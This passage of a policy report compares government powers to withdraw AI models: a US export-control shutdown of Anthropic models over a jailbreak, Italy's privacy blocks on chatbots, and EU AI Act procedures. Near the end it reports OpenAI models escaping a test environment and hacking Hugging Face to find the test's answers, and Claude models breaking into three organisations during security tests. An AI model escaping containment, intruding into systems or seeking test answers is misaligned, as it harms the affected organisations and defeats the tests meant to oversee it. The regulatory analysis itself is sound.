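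The classifier dealt with the jailbreak, but most of the other terms concerned future models or the government's own research. Nothing suggests that Lutnick asked for anything improper, but he had imposed the order, he decided what would end it, and he had published no conditions beforehand that could limit what he asked for. No law required the department to approve Fable, yet he later wrote that it had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

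### Reports from interested parties

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and sells access to its models, but it also sells its own models. A shutdown would hurt Amazon's stake in and business with Anthropic but might help sales of its own models, so Amazon's interests are not enough to explain why Jassy spoke up. The known facts are consistent with a routine warning, since Amazon told Anthropic first and Jassy was on a call arranged for another purpose. Fortune (2026) reported on 14 June that it was unclear whether the White House had asked Amazon to run the tests. Amazon may not have been the only company involved, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*.

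An agency could not establish Amazon's motive in a day, but it would not need to if it could test Amazon's claim. Competitors, investors and large customers have the engineers and access to find faults that a government laboratory might miss. Barring them from reporting would deprive the agency of much of the best evidence, so the useful rules are those that govern how it handles the reports it receives.

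Warnings about an AI model should go in writing to a technical body and state the sender's financial interests. Jassy gave his warning orally to the Treasury Secretary, whose department does not test AI models. The Atlantic Council proposes that CAISI review models for safety and that the export bureau restrict a model only on the basis of a written finding from CAISI. The Council adds that CAISI is underfunded and has no confirmed director, so it would have to grow before taking on this role.

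The developer should receive the report too, in confidence if necessary. On 12 June Anthropic believed, but was not sure, that a report it had seen was the basis for the order. The testers should then try the technique on comparable models, including any the sender makes. In June this would have shown officials that other companies' models could do the same thing. It would also make a selective report less useful to a competitor, whose own product would face the same test. The sender should answer questions about the evidence and take no part in the decision.

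Formal rules might discourage companies from coming forward. Those that do could declare their interests to the agency privately, which would remove some of the deterrent. Developers that report their own faults are harder to reassure. The Atlantic Council warns that developers may stop sharing information with CAISI if their disclosures can be used against them, and suggests that the thresholds for a review should not depend on what firms volunteer.

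Anthropic is drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attack requires and how easily others could find the technique. If Anthropic's tests are right, the June jailbreak would have scored low on the first measure. A shared scale would make it harder to shut one model down for a fault that officials tolerate in another. But the companies writing it will also report one another's faults and answer for their own, so an agency that relied on the scale would need the power to change it.

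### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order took a much gentler approach, setting up a voluntary review of models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models" after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the government and the developer choose together. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which was already fighting Anthropic in court.

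The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence. However, another clause preserves every power agencies already have by law, so the disclaimer did not prevent Commerce from using export controls. A third clause says that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer that found the voluntary review compulsory in practice could not sue based on the disclaimer.

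OpenAI was the next company to release a major model, launching GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day Lutnick eased the controls on Mythos. It limited the launch to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said officials had asked for the limited release, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress regards this sequence as licensing in all but name. OpenAI could legally have refused, but it had just seen two of Anthropic's models shut down after Anthropic reportedly turned down a request.

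Just Security had predicted that courts would quickly stop any permit system that lacked a basis in statute. That may be true of a formal permit system, but a request gives a court much less to review, particularly when the company agrees to it.

The finished framework was still unpublished in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether a developer may still share a model with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress analysis, so the two critiques are not independent, but the gaps are real. The order specifies which official decides whether a model is covered, but not who decides that a review is over or whether a developer can object to the result.

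### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In the autumn the administration turned towards self-policing. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is what the administration now prefers to call artificial intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. Under the accord, an external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

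Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it provides for no government-appointed auditor and no common test method. Companies therefore appear free to choose and pay their own auditors, who would have a financial reason not to offend them. An auditor who finds a serious danger can report it to the board committee, but nothing in the published descriptions of the accord allows the auditor or the government to halt a release.

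Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. The vice chairs are the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the federal personnel office, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the risk assessment of Anthropic while negotiating the company's contract. Pete Hegseth is a member, and Sacks takes part as an outsider, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to submit its recommendations.

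The task force's only known task so far is to advise, but Clayton has described a tougher role. In an interview covered by MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*, he said the public wants to know that "the government is the cop on the beat". He also said the force was considering whether to require companies to report incidents. One of his examples was 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's AI agents had submitted to the State Department during testing. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the force lacks a durable strategy authorised by Congress.

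In early December the companies agreed to set up their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have the independent committee that oversees the teams meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, a Czech news report. The report says the committee will judge whether the companies are keeping to the accord. There is no published rule for what happens if a company misses a date. Commerce can still send another letter like the one of 12 June. That power is the only compulsory part of the system, and it is subject to the fewest rules.

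### Arbitrary licensing or a necessary emergency power

Transformer calls the shutdown the worst version of a licensing system. The government acted after the model was on sale, without a formal test or an agreed limit, and against a company it was already fighting. Transformer concludes that outsiders can hardly tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt Anthropic. Other developers could reasonably infer that good relations with the White House matter as much as good safeguards.

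The government's best defence is that it needed to act quickly. Fable had been on sale for three days, and a model that really could help strangers attack banks or power grids might do so before a hearing began. A Commerce spokesman, Benno Kass, told Semafor that the department had worked diligently "in just two weeks" to protect security and American leadership in AI. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. Two days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive had called in an essay for mandatory outside testing and for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism.

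This justifies a temporary order on a Friday evening, based on incomplete evidence, but not two further weeks without published reasons, which officials could have written over the weekend while the models stayed off. The Atlantic Council would require a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before any such order. Congressional committees would receive the finding within 48 hours, and the order would lapse after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence. The 30-day limit would not have affected the June order, since the controls ended after 18 days. The written finding would have helped more, because officials would have had to choose whether the reason for the order was a jailbreak, weak government networks or an unsuitable foreign partner.

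A milder measure might also have been enough. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, criticises the lack of proportionate remedies between inaction and a shutdown. Anthropic's new classifier is one such remedy, since it sends blocked requests to an older model and leaves the rest of Fable available. Officials could have asked Anthropic to send all security-related requests to the older model until the classifier was ready. If Sacks is right that Anthropic refused to fix the fault, asking would have failed and some compulsion was needed. But export law gave Lutnick no direct power to order the repair, and he could compel the company only by requiring a licence for the whole model.

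## Italy's data protection authority and its blocks on chatbots

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante), can in effect block a chatbot, and no minister may instruct it. By contrast, when the US Commerce Department shut down Anthropic's two models, the same cabinet member issued the order and decided when to lift it. The Garante enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. Between 2023 and 2025 it ordered the companies behind Replika, ChatGPT and DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy. A chatbot has to process whatever its users type, so a company can obey such an order only by ceasing to serve people in Italy.

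These orders applied only in Italy and were based on privacy law. The Garante could not have used the same power against a model solely because it was good at hacking. The EU's AI Act provides separate powers over AI products.

### Complete independence

Each house of parliament elects two of the Garante's four members, under a voting method meant to leave some seats for the opposition. Members serve seven years and cannot seek reappointment. They choose their own president, whose vote breaks ties, and the staff answer to them, not to a ministry. The current board's term expires in 2027, according to ADVANT Nctm's *2025 annual report of the Italian Data Protection Authority* (2026).

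EU law requires this distance from government. Under Article 52 of the GDPR, a data protection authority must act with "complete independence". Its members may not seek or take instructions from anyone, and they must avoid outside work that conflicts with the post. The state must give the authority enough money and staff, and may audit its accounts only in ways that don't affect its independence. Under Article 53, a member can lose the post early only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of office.

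The EU's Court of Justice had already read the phrase strictly in 2010, under an earlier law, in *Commission v Germany* (C-518/07). German state governments supervised the authorities that policed private companies' use of data. The Court held that the mere risk of political influence breached the rule, because an authority that knows a government can overrule it may start to guess what the government wants. It added that a government might have contracts with a company or want access to its databases. Germany had argued that the authorities needed independence only from the companies, and that government supervision kept them answerable to voters. The Court replied that parliament could still appoint the authorities' members, define their powers and demand reports, and that courts could review their decisions. In 2014 the Court ruled against Hungary for cutting short a data protection commissioner's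 term during a reorganisation.

The Garante has a financial reason to prefer a fine to a warning. Half of the money from its fines goes to its own budget, according to *GDPR Enforcement in Italy* (2026), a guide by the law firm CMS. The Garante collected more than €37 million in fines in 2025.

### From first report to order

Article 58 of the GDPR lets an authority restrict data processing temporarily or permanently, up to a complete ban. The Garante can open a case on its own initiative, and anyone can send it a complaint or a tip. In 2025 it answered 4,288 complaints and 145,846 other reports, according to Garante Privacy's *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (2026), a summary of its annual report. Its staff investigate, sometimes with a specialist unit of the Guardia di Finanza, Italy's finance police. The secretary-general submits observations, one board member presents the case, and the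 board votes. The same organisation therefore investigates and decides cases, but a company can challenge a decision in an ordinary court within 30 days, or 60 if it is abroad.

In an emergency, the authority's president can act alone. The board must ratify his order at its next meeting, within 30 days, or the order loses its effect from the day he made it. Lutnick's letter had no similar requirement and ran until further notice. But because the president's three colleagues are the ones who ratify the order, the rule guards more against haste than against a bias they share with him.

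Under the GDPR's one-stop shop, the authority of the EU country where a company has its main office normally leads cross-border cases. Article 66 allows another national authority to step in when people's rights need urgent protection, but only on its own territory and for at most three months. The Garante did not need this exception because none of the three chatbot companies had a recognised European base when the Garante stopped its service.

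### Replika and ChatGPT

Replika is a chatbot that acts as a friend or romantic partner. On 2 February 2023 the Garante ordered its American maker, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. Tests had shown the chatbot giving replies unsuitable for children, and Luka asked new users only for their name, email address and gender. The Garante also found that Luka could not rely on a contract with users too young to make one. It suspended the order that June on conditions that included age checks and a clearer privacy notice. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million, partly because the new age checks still had gaps.

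The Garante used its emergency procedure against OpenAI on 30 March 2023. Ten days earlier, a fault in ChatGPT had let some users see the titles of other people's conversations, and the Garante learned of it from the press. It also objected that OpenAI had shown no legal basis for training on personal data, told people too little about it and did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking access from Italy. Blocking a country is much easier than excluding foreigners, which Lutnick's letter demanded of Anthropic, because a company can estimate a user's location from the internet connection.

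On 11 April, after OpenAI offered to cooperate, the Garante agreed to suspend the ban if the company took a list of measures. OpenAI made its privacy policy easier to find and gave EU users a form to opt out of having their data used for training, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*. ChatGPT returned at the end of April, about four weeks after it became unavailable.

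This was a fairly good form of conditional release, because the Garante gave OpenAI written conditions that addressed the faults identified in the original order. Its weakness was that the service came back before OpenAI had met all of them. OpenAI was required to run an information campaign in the Italian mass media by 15 May, and the Garante later accused it of never doing so. By then the ban was over, and the Garante imposed a fine instead.

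### DeepSeek and the limits of an order

DeepSeek's chatbot app was downloaded millions of times within days of its release in January 2025. On 28 January the Garante wrote to the two Chinese companies behind it. They replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that they had removed the app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing the data of people in Italy (Garante Privacy, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025*, 2025).

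The Garante clearly had jurisdiction, because the GDPR covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU and the Garante had checked that the website still worked in Italy. It also found that the companies had given evasive answers, published a privacy policy only in English, stored users' data in China without the required safeguards and appointed no representative in Europe. Its procedure is easier to criticise, because the board acted two days after its first letter and called the limitation "definitive" while stating that its investigation was still incomplete. A temporary order would have protected users just as quickly.

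The Garante announced in a press release that it "blocks" DeepSeek. Longo's *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* calls that word optimistic in hindsight. The website stayed open, and people who had already downloaded the app could keep using it. The Garante wrote to an association of smaller internet providers to point out the offence, but it could not order them to block the site. Italian law allows such blocking for pirated football and illegal betting, but not for privacy breaches. The Garante told the newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore that it could not enforce its measures without this power, and considered asking parliament for it.

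Another Italian regulator had more success with the same companies. The AGCM, which enforces competition and consumer protection law, opened a case in April 2025 because DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough that its answers might be false. This time the companies asked to see the file, attended a hearing and negotiated. According to the AGCM's decision (2025), they promised a permanent warning in Italian and a full Italian translation of their terms, the first time the site would be adapted for a single country. The AGCM made these commitments binding and closed the case (Reuters, *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek after commitments to warn of AI 'hallucination'*, 2026).

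The same companies that had denied entering the Italian market were now preparing a version of their service for Italians. Both authorities needed DeepSeek's cooperation, and it most likely cooperated only with the AGCM because the AGCM asked for much less. The AGCM wanted a few labels and translations, while the Garante's order would have ended the service in Italy.

The two regulators' approaches also conflicted, since the AGCM had agreed its settlement on the assumption that Italians would keep using a service whose handling of their data the Garante had declared unlawful. A third authority, the communications regulator AGCom, claimed the case, arguing that DeepSeek worked like a search engine. On 10 December 2025, more than ten months after the Garante's order, AGCM officials sought to rebut this by asking the chatbot how it was and putting its friendly reply on file.

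Even the app's disappearance had little to do with the order, because DeepSeek had already withdrawn it voluntarily. Giving the Garante the power to block websites would help, although determined users could get round a block with software that hides their location. That power would also let a privacy regulator control what people can reach online, so a court should approve each block or review it within days. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models and run them on their own computer, but those copies need not send any data to China, so the Garante would have less reason to pursue them.

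### The OpenAI fine and the Rome court

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for failing to report the data breach, training without a demonstrated legal basis, being insufficiently transparent, not checking users' ages and not running the earlier campaign. It also ordered a new six-month campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet. The court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee for the full amount, and annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026.

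Judge Damiana Colla's reasons for the judgment (Tribunale di Roma, 2026) concern only which country's authority should have decided the case. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary, which the Irish authority recognised as the company's European base on 15 February 2024. The Garante had opened its formal penalty case three weeks earlier. It argued that it could still punish breaches OpenAI had completed before 15 February, and it sent the Irish authority only the files on continuing breaches.

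Colla replied that a pending case moves to the lead authority as long as no final decision has been made. She relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which is made up of the EU's national authorities. She reasoned that if jurisdiction depended on whether a breach was complete or continuing, a court would have to examine the merits before knowing who could decide the case. Other national authorities had already passed their OpenAI files to Ireland.

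Her rule is clear and easy to apply, but it lets a company change its regulator during an investigation by opening an office elsewhere. The new lead authority can still continue the case, so the company does not gain immunity. The ruling also did not clear OpenAI. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga note that the court never examined whether the company had complied with the GDPR. The Garante had more than ten months between the ban and the Irish recognition, and could have avoided the problem by finishing in that time.

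The 2023 ban was not before the court. But if the Garante wanted to stop ChatGPT today, it would normally have to leave the case to Ireland's regulator or use the three-month emergency procedure. It keeps all its powers over companies with no European office, such as DeepSeek, but it has the fewest means to make them comply.

### The criminal inquiry and what independence leaves open

On 15 January 2026, finance police searched the Garante's headquarters. Prosecutors in Rome were investigating the president, Pasquale Stanzione, and the three other board members over suspected embezzlement and corruption (Reuters, *Italy's privacy watchdog, scourge of US big tech, hit by corruption probe*, 2026). The inquiry followed broadcasts by *Report*, an investigative programme on Italian state television. None of the reported allegations concerns the chatbot orders.

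Avvenire's *Perquisizioni al Garante della privacy, indagato il presidente Stanzione* (2026) quotes the search warrant, which alleges that hospitality and running costs rose from just over €20,000 in 2021 to about €400,000 in 2024. Prosecutors also suspect that members accepted airline status cards worth €6,000 each from ITA Airways, on which the authority had imposed only a formal sanction. According to the warrant, the airline's data protection officer in 2022 and 2023 belonged to a law firm founded by one of the members, Guido Scorza. Prosecutors are also investigating a proposed fine on Meta over its smart glasses. The authority reduced the fine and then cancelled it for procedural defects.

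Stanzione said he was "absolutely serene", and the other members denied any wrongdoing. Il Foglio's *Indagine sul Garante della Privacy* (2026) reports that ITA says it granted the cards under its internal procedures. Il Sole 24 Ore reported that Scorza resigned, citing respect for the people who had built the authority. In June, Ottopagine's *Garante Privacy, la Corte dei conti indaga sulle spese del collegio* (2026) reported that the Court of Auditors, which checks public spending, was examining the board's expenses too. Manzo's *Ranucci invita De Luca e snobba Stanzione*, written after Scorza's resignation, describes Stanzione and other members as still under criminal investigation. The three remaining members were still in office when the authority presented its annual report in July.

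Independence from ministers protected the Garante from one kind of pressure. Deputy prime minister Matteo Salvini publicly called the ChatGPT block disproportionate in April 2023, but the Garante kept it in place until OpenAI agreed to changes.

A rule against ministerial instructions does not stop a company from approaching the members directly to ask for leniency. The GDPR bans members from conflicting outside work, but a conflict involving a former partner's clients or a spouse's firm is avoided only if someone enforces a duty to step aside. Political parties also retain influence through the choice of members. Delay is even harder to police. In *Independence as Immunity* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Pietro Paolo Gilardino warns that an authority can spare a company by letting a deadline pass, which leaves far less evidence than a bribe. Outsiders would struggle to tell deliberate delay from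 overwork.

Gilardino proposes a European ombudsman who would investigate the conduct and finances of data protection authorities but have no power over their rulings. He also proposes mandatory reviews by authorities in other countries. An ombudsman would require a change to the GDPR. Italy could act sooner by making the Garante publish its members' expenses, their declared interests and the reasons any case lapsed. Article 52 of the GDPR already allows financial audits, and the Court of Auditors has shown that an outside body can examine an authority's accounts without influencing a decision about a chatbot.

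Removing members is more delicate. If parliament could dismiss them as soon as prosecutors opened an inquiry, a majority could easily replace members whose decisions it disliked. Without any power of suspension, though, members under investigation go on deciding cases about large companies, as the three in Rome have done since January. The law could let a judge suspend a member for a fixed period, based on the evidence, so that neither the government nor the board controlled the outcome.

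## The European Union's powers to withdraw AI models and systems

The Garante could stop a chatbot only in Italy, and only for breaking privacy law. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to take an AI model off the market in all 27 member states because of the dangers the model poses. The power comes from the AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI much as the EU regulates machinery or toys. Makers must meet certain requirements, and public authorities can remove products that fall short. The Act allows restriction orders against particular models or systems but not a ban on a developer as such, though for a company with only one successful product the effect would be almost the same.

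### Who handles which product

The Act distinguishes general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, from AI systems, which are the finished products people use. National market surveillance authorities act against systems. Only the Commission can act against models, which it does through its AI Office.

The EU changed this division in July 2026 with a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The AI Office now has sole responsibility for most systems developed by the same company or corporate group as their underlying model. It also handles systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible for some systems that need specialist supervision, including those in medical devices, critical infrastructure, policing and the courts.

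ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek's chatbot all run on their makers' own models, so national authorities have little say over them under the Act. An authority that suspects a breach can send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the AI Office must reply within four months that it will act or explain why it won't. Central enforcement spares companies 27 different national rulings on one chatbot, but it also means no other regulator can apply the Act to these products if the AI Office is too timid.

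The Omnibus also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. It did so partly because member states had been late in setting up their authorities. Most of these rules now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products start on 2 August 2028. Until then, national authorities mainly enforce the Act's prohibitions and its duties to label chatbots and AI-generated content.

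### Withdrawing a system

Suppose a Spanish company sells an app that turns photos of people into nude pictures without their consent, using a model someone else developed. The AI Act has prohibited such apps since 2 December 2026. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the amendments marked, sets out what happens next.

The Spanish authority evaluates the app and, if it breaks the rules, tells the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within a deadline of at most 15 working days. If the company does too little, the authority must provisionally restrict or ban the app in Spain. It then notifies the Commission and the other member states, giving its evidence and the company's arguments.

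The Commission and the other authorities have 30 days to object. If nobody does, the ban counts as justified and the other countries must restrict the app too. If someone objects, the Commission consults the Spanish authority and the company, and must rule within 60 days of the original notification. Depending on the ruling, either every member state restricts the app or Spain lifts its ban. In cases that don't involve a prohibited practice, the periods are three months for objections and six months for the ruling.

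This procedure makes it hard for one government to protect a favoured domestic company, because an authority in any country where the product is on sale can open a case. It is a less reliable safeguard against a wrongful ban. An overworked authority in another country may let the 30 days pass without studying the file, and its failure to object then helps extend the ban across the EU. The company could still appeal.

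An authority can even act against a high-risk system that complies with every rule if the system still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. The Commission again decides whether the measure is justified. This power is useful because written limits go out of date quickly, but it gives officials more discretion than any other part of the procedure.

The AI Office takes the place of the national authority for the systems it supervises. It can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge checks that the inspection is not arbitrary or excessive but may not review whether it is necessary. Before finding a breach, the AI Office must tell the company its preliminary findings and the measures it is considering. The company can offer commitments, which the AI Office can make binding, much as the AGCM did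 with DeepSeek. If the company breaks them, the AI Office can reopen the case.

A company that defies the AI Office faces penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. As a last resort against a serious risk, the AI Office can use the EU's 2019 market surveillance law to make internet companies restrict access to a website. The Garante had no such power against DeepSeek. Unlike the Garante, the AI Office does not profit from its fines, because they go into the EU's general budget. But it can charge a company found in breach for the cost of the investigation.

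The Commission has drafted rules for these cases. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year time limit for imposing fines, up to ten years in total. Companies would see the case file only through outside advisers. This would protect other firms' secrets, but a developer's own engineers are often best placed to find a mistake in a test. When the US government shut down Fable, Anthropic's staff reran the disputed tests on other models.

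### Withdrawing a model

Ordinary users have no formal way to complain about models. The AI Office's public complaints tool excludes the duties that apply to model makers, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Insiders can report anonymously through a separate tool, and national authorities can ask the Commission to act. Companies that build products on someone else's model can also complain. Some of them compete with the model's maker, but the Act requires them to state only the facts and the rule they think the maker broke, not their commercial interests.

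The scientific panel has 60 members, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The Commission selects them for their expertise and their independence from AI companies. The panel can send a warning called a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the class with "systemic risk". Makers of models in this class must assess and reduce dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

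*A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) explains that the Act presumes a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, and that the Commission can also classify models below that threshold as posing systemic risk. The paper warns that wealthy developers could contest the classification to delay the stricter rules.

The Commission does not have to act on an alert. If it does, it usually starts by requesting documents, and it can fine a company for incorrect or missing answers. The AI Office can then test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, including members of the panel. The company must provide access, which can include source code. Before testing, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, made up of member state representatives, but the Board has no veto.

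Under the main provision, *Article 93* (European Commission), the Commission may request that a company take steps to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although the Act calls these requests, a company that refuses can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, under Article 101. As with systems, the company can offer commitments that the Commission can make binding.

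Article 93 sets a stricter condition for asking a company to reduce a systemic risk than for asking it to withdraw a model. Before requesting risk reduction, the Commission must have evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern", whereas a withdrawal request need only be "necessary and appropriate". The EU's courts would probably demand strong evidence for a withdrawal anyway, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate. But the Act doesn't specify which test result would lead to a model's removal from the European market, and Article 93 contains no procedure for readmitting a withdrawn model. The Commission could fix both problems by naming a test and a required score in each request.

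The AI Act sets no timetable for these steps. Under the 2019 law, a company has at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts, and the AI Act gives model makers the same right. In an urgent case, the Commission can act first and hear the company as soon as possible afterwards, but it must state its exact grounds from the start. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, which gave no reasons, would not have met that requirement.

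### A regulator inside a political executive

Article 70 of the Act requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias" (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 70 AI Act*). This is weaker than the "complete independence" that the GDPR guarantees the Garante. Article 70 doesn't explicitly ban ministers from giving the authorities instructions, nor does it protect officials from removal. Governments can also give the job to existing bodies. Germany's contact point is the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications and energy, while Italy's is its national cybersecurity agency, which answers to the prime minister.

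Even this weaker duty covers only the national authorities. The AI Office is not a separate legal entity, since the Act defines every reference to it as a reference to the Commission (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Its officials work for the 27 commissioners, whom national governments propose and the European Parliament approves as a group. The EU treaties forbid commissioners from taking instructions from any government, but do not stop them from weighing an enforcement case against the Commission's other aims.

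Those aims include trade. The Commission negotiates with the United States for the whole EU, and most frontier developers are American. After it announced a fine of €890 million on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A commissioner who expects new tariffs on European cars has a reason, unrelated to the safety of OpenAI's models, to delay a case against the company.

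Industrial policy could push the Commission the other way. Henna Virkkunen, the executive vice-president who speaks for the Commission on the AI Act, is also responsible for "tech sovereignty", the effort to make Europe less dependent on foreign technology. Withdrawing an American model would help European developers such as Mistral. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter in which campaigners and researchers urged EU leaders to enforce the Act fully and argued that doing so would benefit European companies. A company facing withdrawal would surely quote that argument in court, even though the letter was mainly about safety and almost any rule for frontier developers will help their European rivals.

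In the Commission's defence, its members decide collectively, by majority, so a single minister could not order a withdrawal on a Friday evening as Lutnick did. The Commission must give reasons for its decisions, and the AI Office must publish any decision that finds a system in breach or accepts commitments from its maker. A company can challenge a decision in the EU's courts, which can annul it or change a fine. The decision normally stays in force during the case, but the court can suspend it. The Google fine also suggests that the Commission will act against a large American company despite the political consequences, although it is unclear from one fine whether pressure affected its size or timing.

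These safeguards protect companies from a wrongful ban much better than they protect the public from a failure to act. Judges can examine the text of a withdrawal decision, but they have almost nothing to review when the Commission quietly leaves a case alone. Collective decisions may make inaction more likely, because every commissioner can object, including the one for trade. The duty to reply to national authorities within four months helps with AI systems, but the Act sets no such deadline for models. The EU could extend this duty to alerts from the scientific panel and require the Commission to publish its replies, with any dangerous technical details removed.

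A more ambitious reform would move enforcement out of the Commission. Novelli and colleagues compare keeping enforcement inside, which gives the Commission the most control, with creating a separate, more independent agency, and they prefer a combination of the two. Since its *Meroni* judgment of 1958, the Court of Justice has limited how much discretion the EU may give to agencies, so the Commission might have to keep the final decision on withdrawing a model. An agency could still investigate and publish its findings. If Commissioners then chose not to act, they would have to explain why they disagreed with the agency's experts.

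### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Omnibus provides for the office to have "adequate resources", but only within the normal budget process, and it specifies no amount. A Commission official told Soares that the office intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with developers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, replied that the first three to six months would set the tone for years.

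In late August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In one, the office asked leading developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models already on sale. In the other, it required more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data to provide them and explain how they were complying with EU copyright rules. Those companies had also stayed away from the office's informal talks, so the office was penalising their failure to engage more than any proven danger.

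The first serious case concerns OpenAI and Anthropic. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, looking for the test's answers. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations during security tests, because an error had left the supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet. The Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected the EU and what they had changed since. It received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

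On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the answers. It has not announced a fine or withdrawal under its powers over models.

It is unclear whether the Act covers the incidents, as Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) noted in October. The Act exempts research and testing before release. But it requires makers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the dangers that arise during development, and people familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to do so. This seems the better reading, since a duty to manage the risks of development would mean little if it did not apply before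 release. Even so, withdrawal would be a poor remedy, because the faults lay partly in how the companies ran their tests, and taking a model away from customers would not fix those faults.

The Commission often uses other laws when it wants information quickly. On 2 December, the first day of the ban on non-consensual nude images, it questioned Google, Apple and Meta about "nudification" apps under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). National authorities and the AI Office share responsibility for enforcing the ban itself, and not every country was ready to do so.

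Member states were supposed to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. In April 2026 the European Commission's list of national contact points, *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*, still had no entry for Austria and marked some appointments as not yet final. Some of these gaps may have closed since, but in July the Omnibus cited delays in setting up national authorities as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. In a country without a working authority, a victim of one of the banned apps could still sue, but would have to pay for lawyers and gather evidence alone.

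## The World Bank's system for debarring companies

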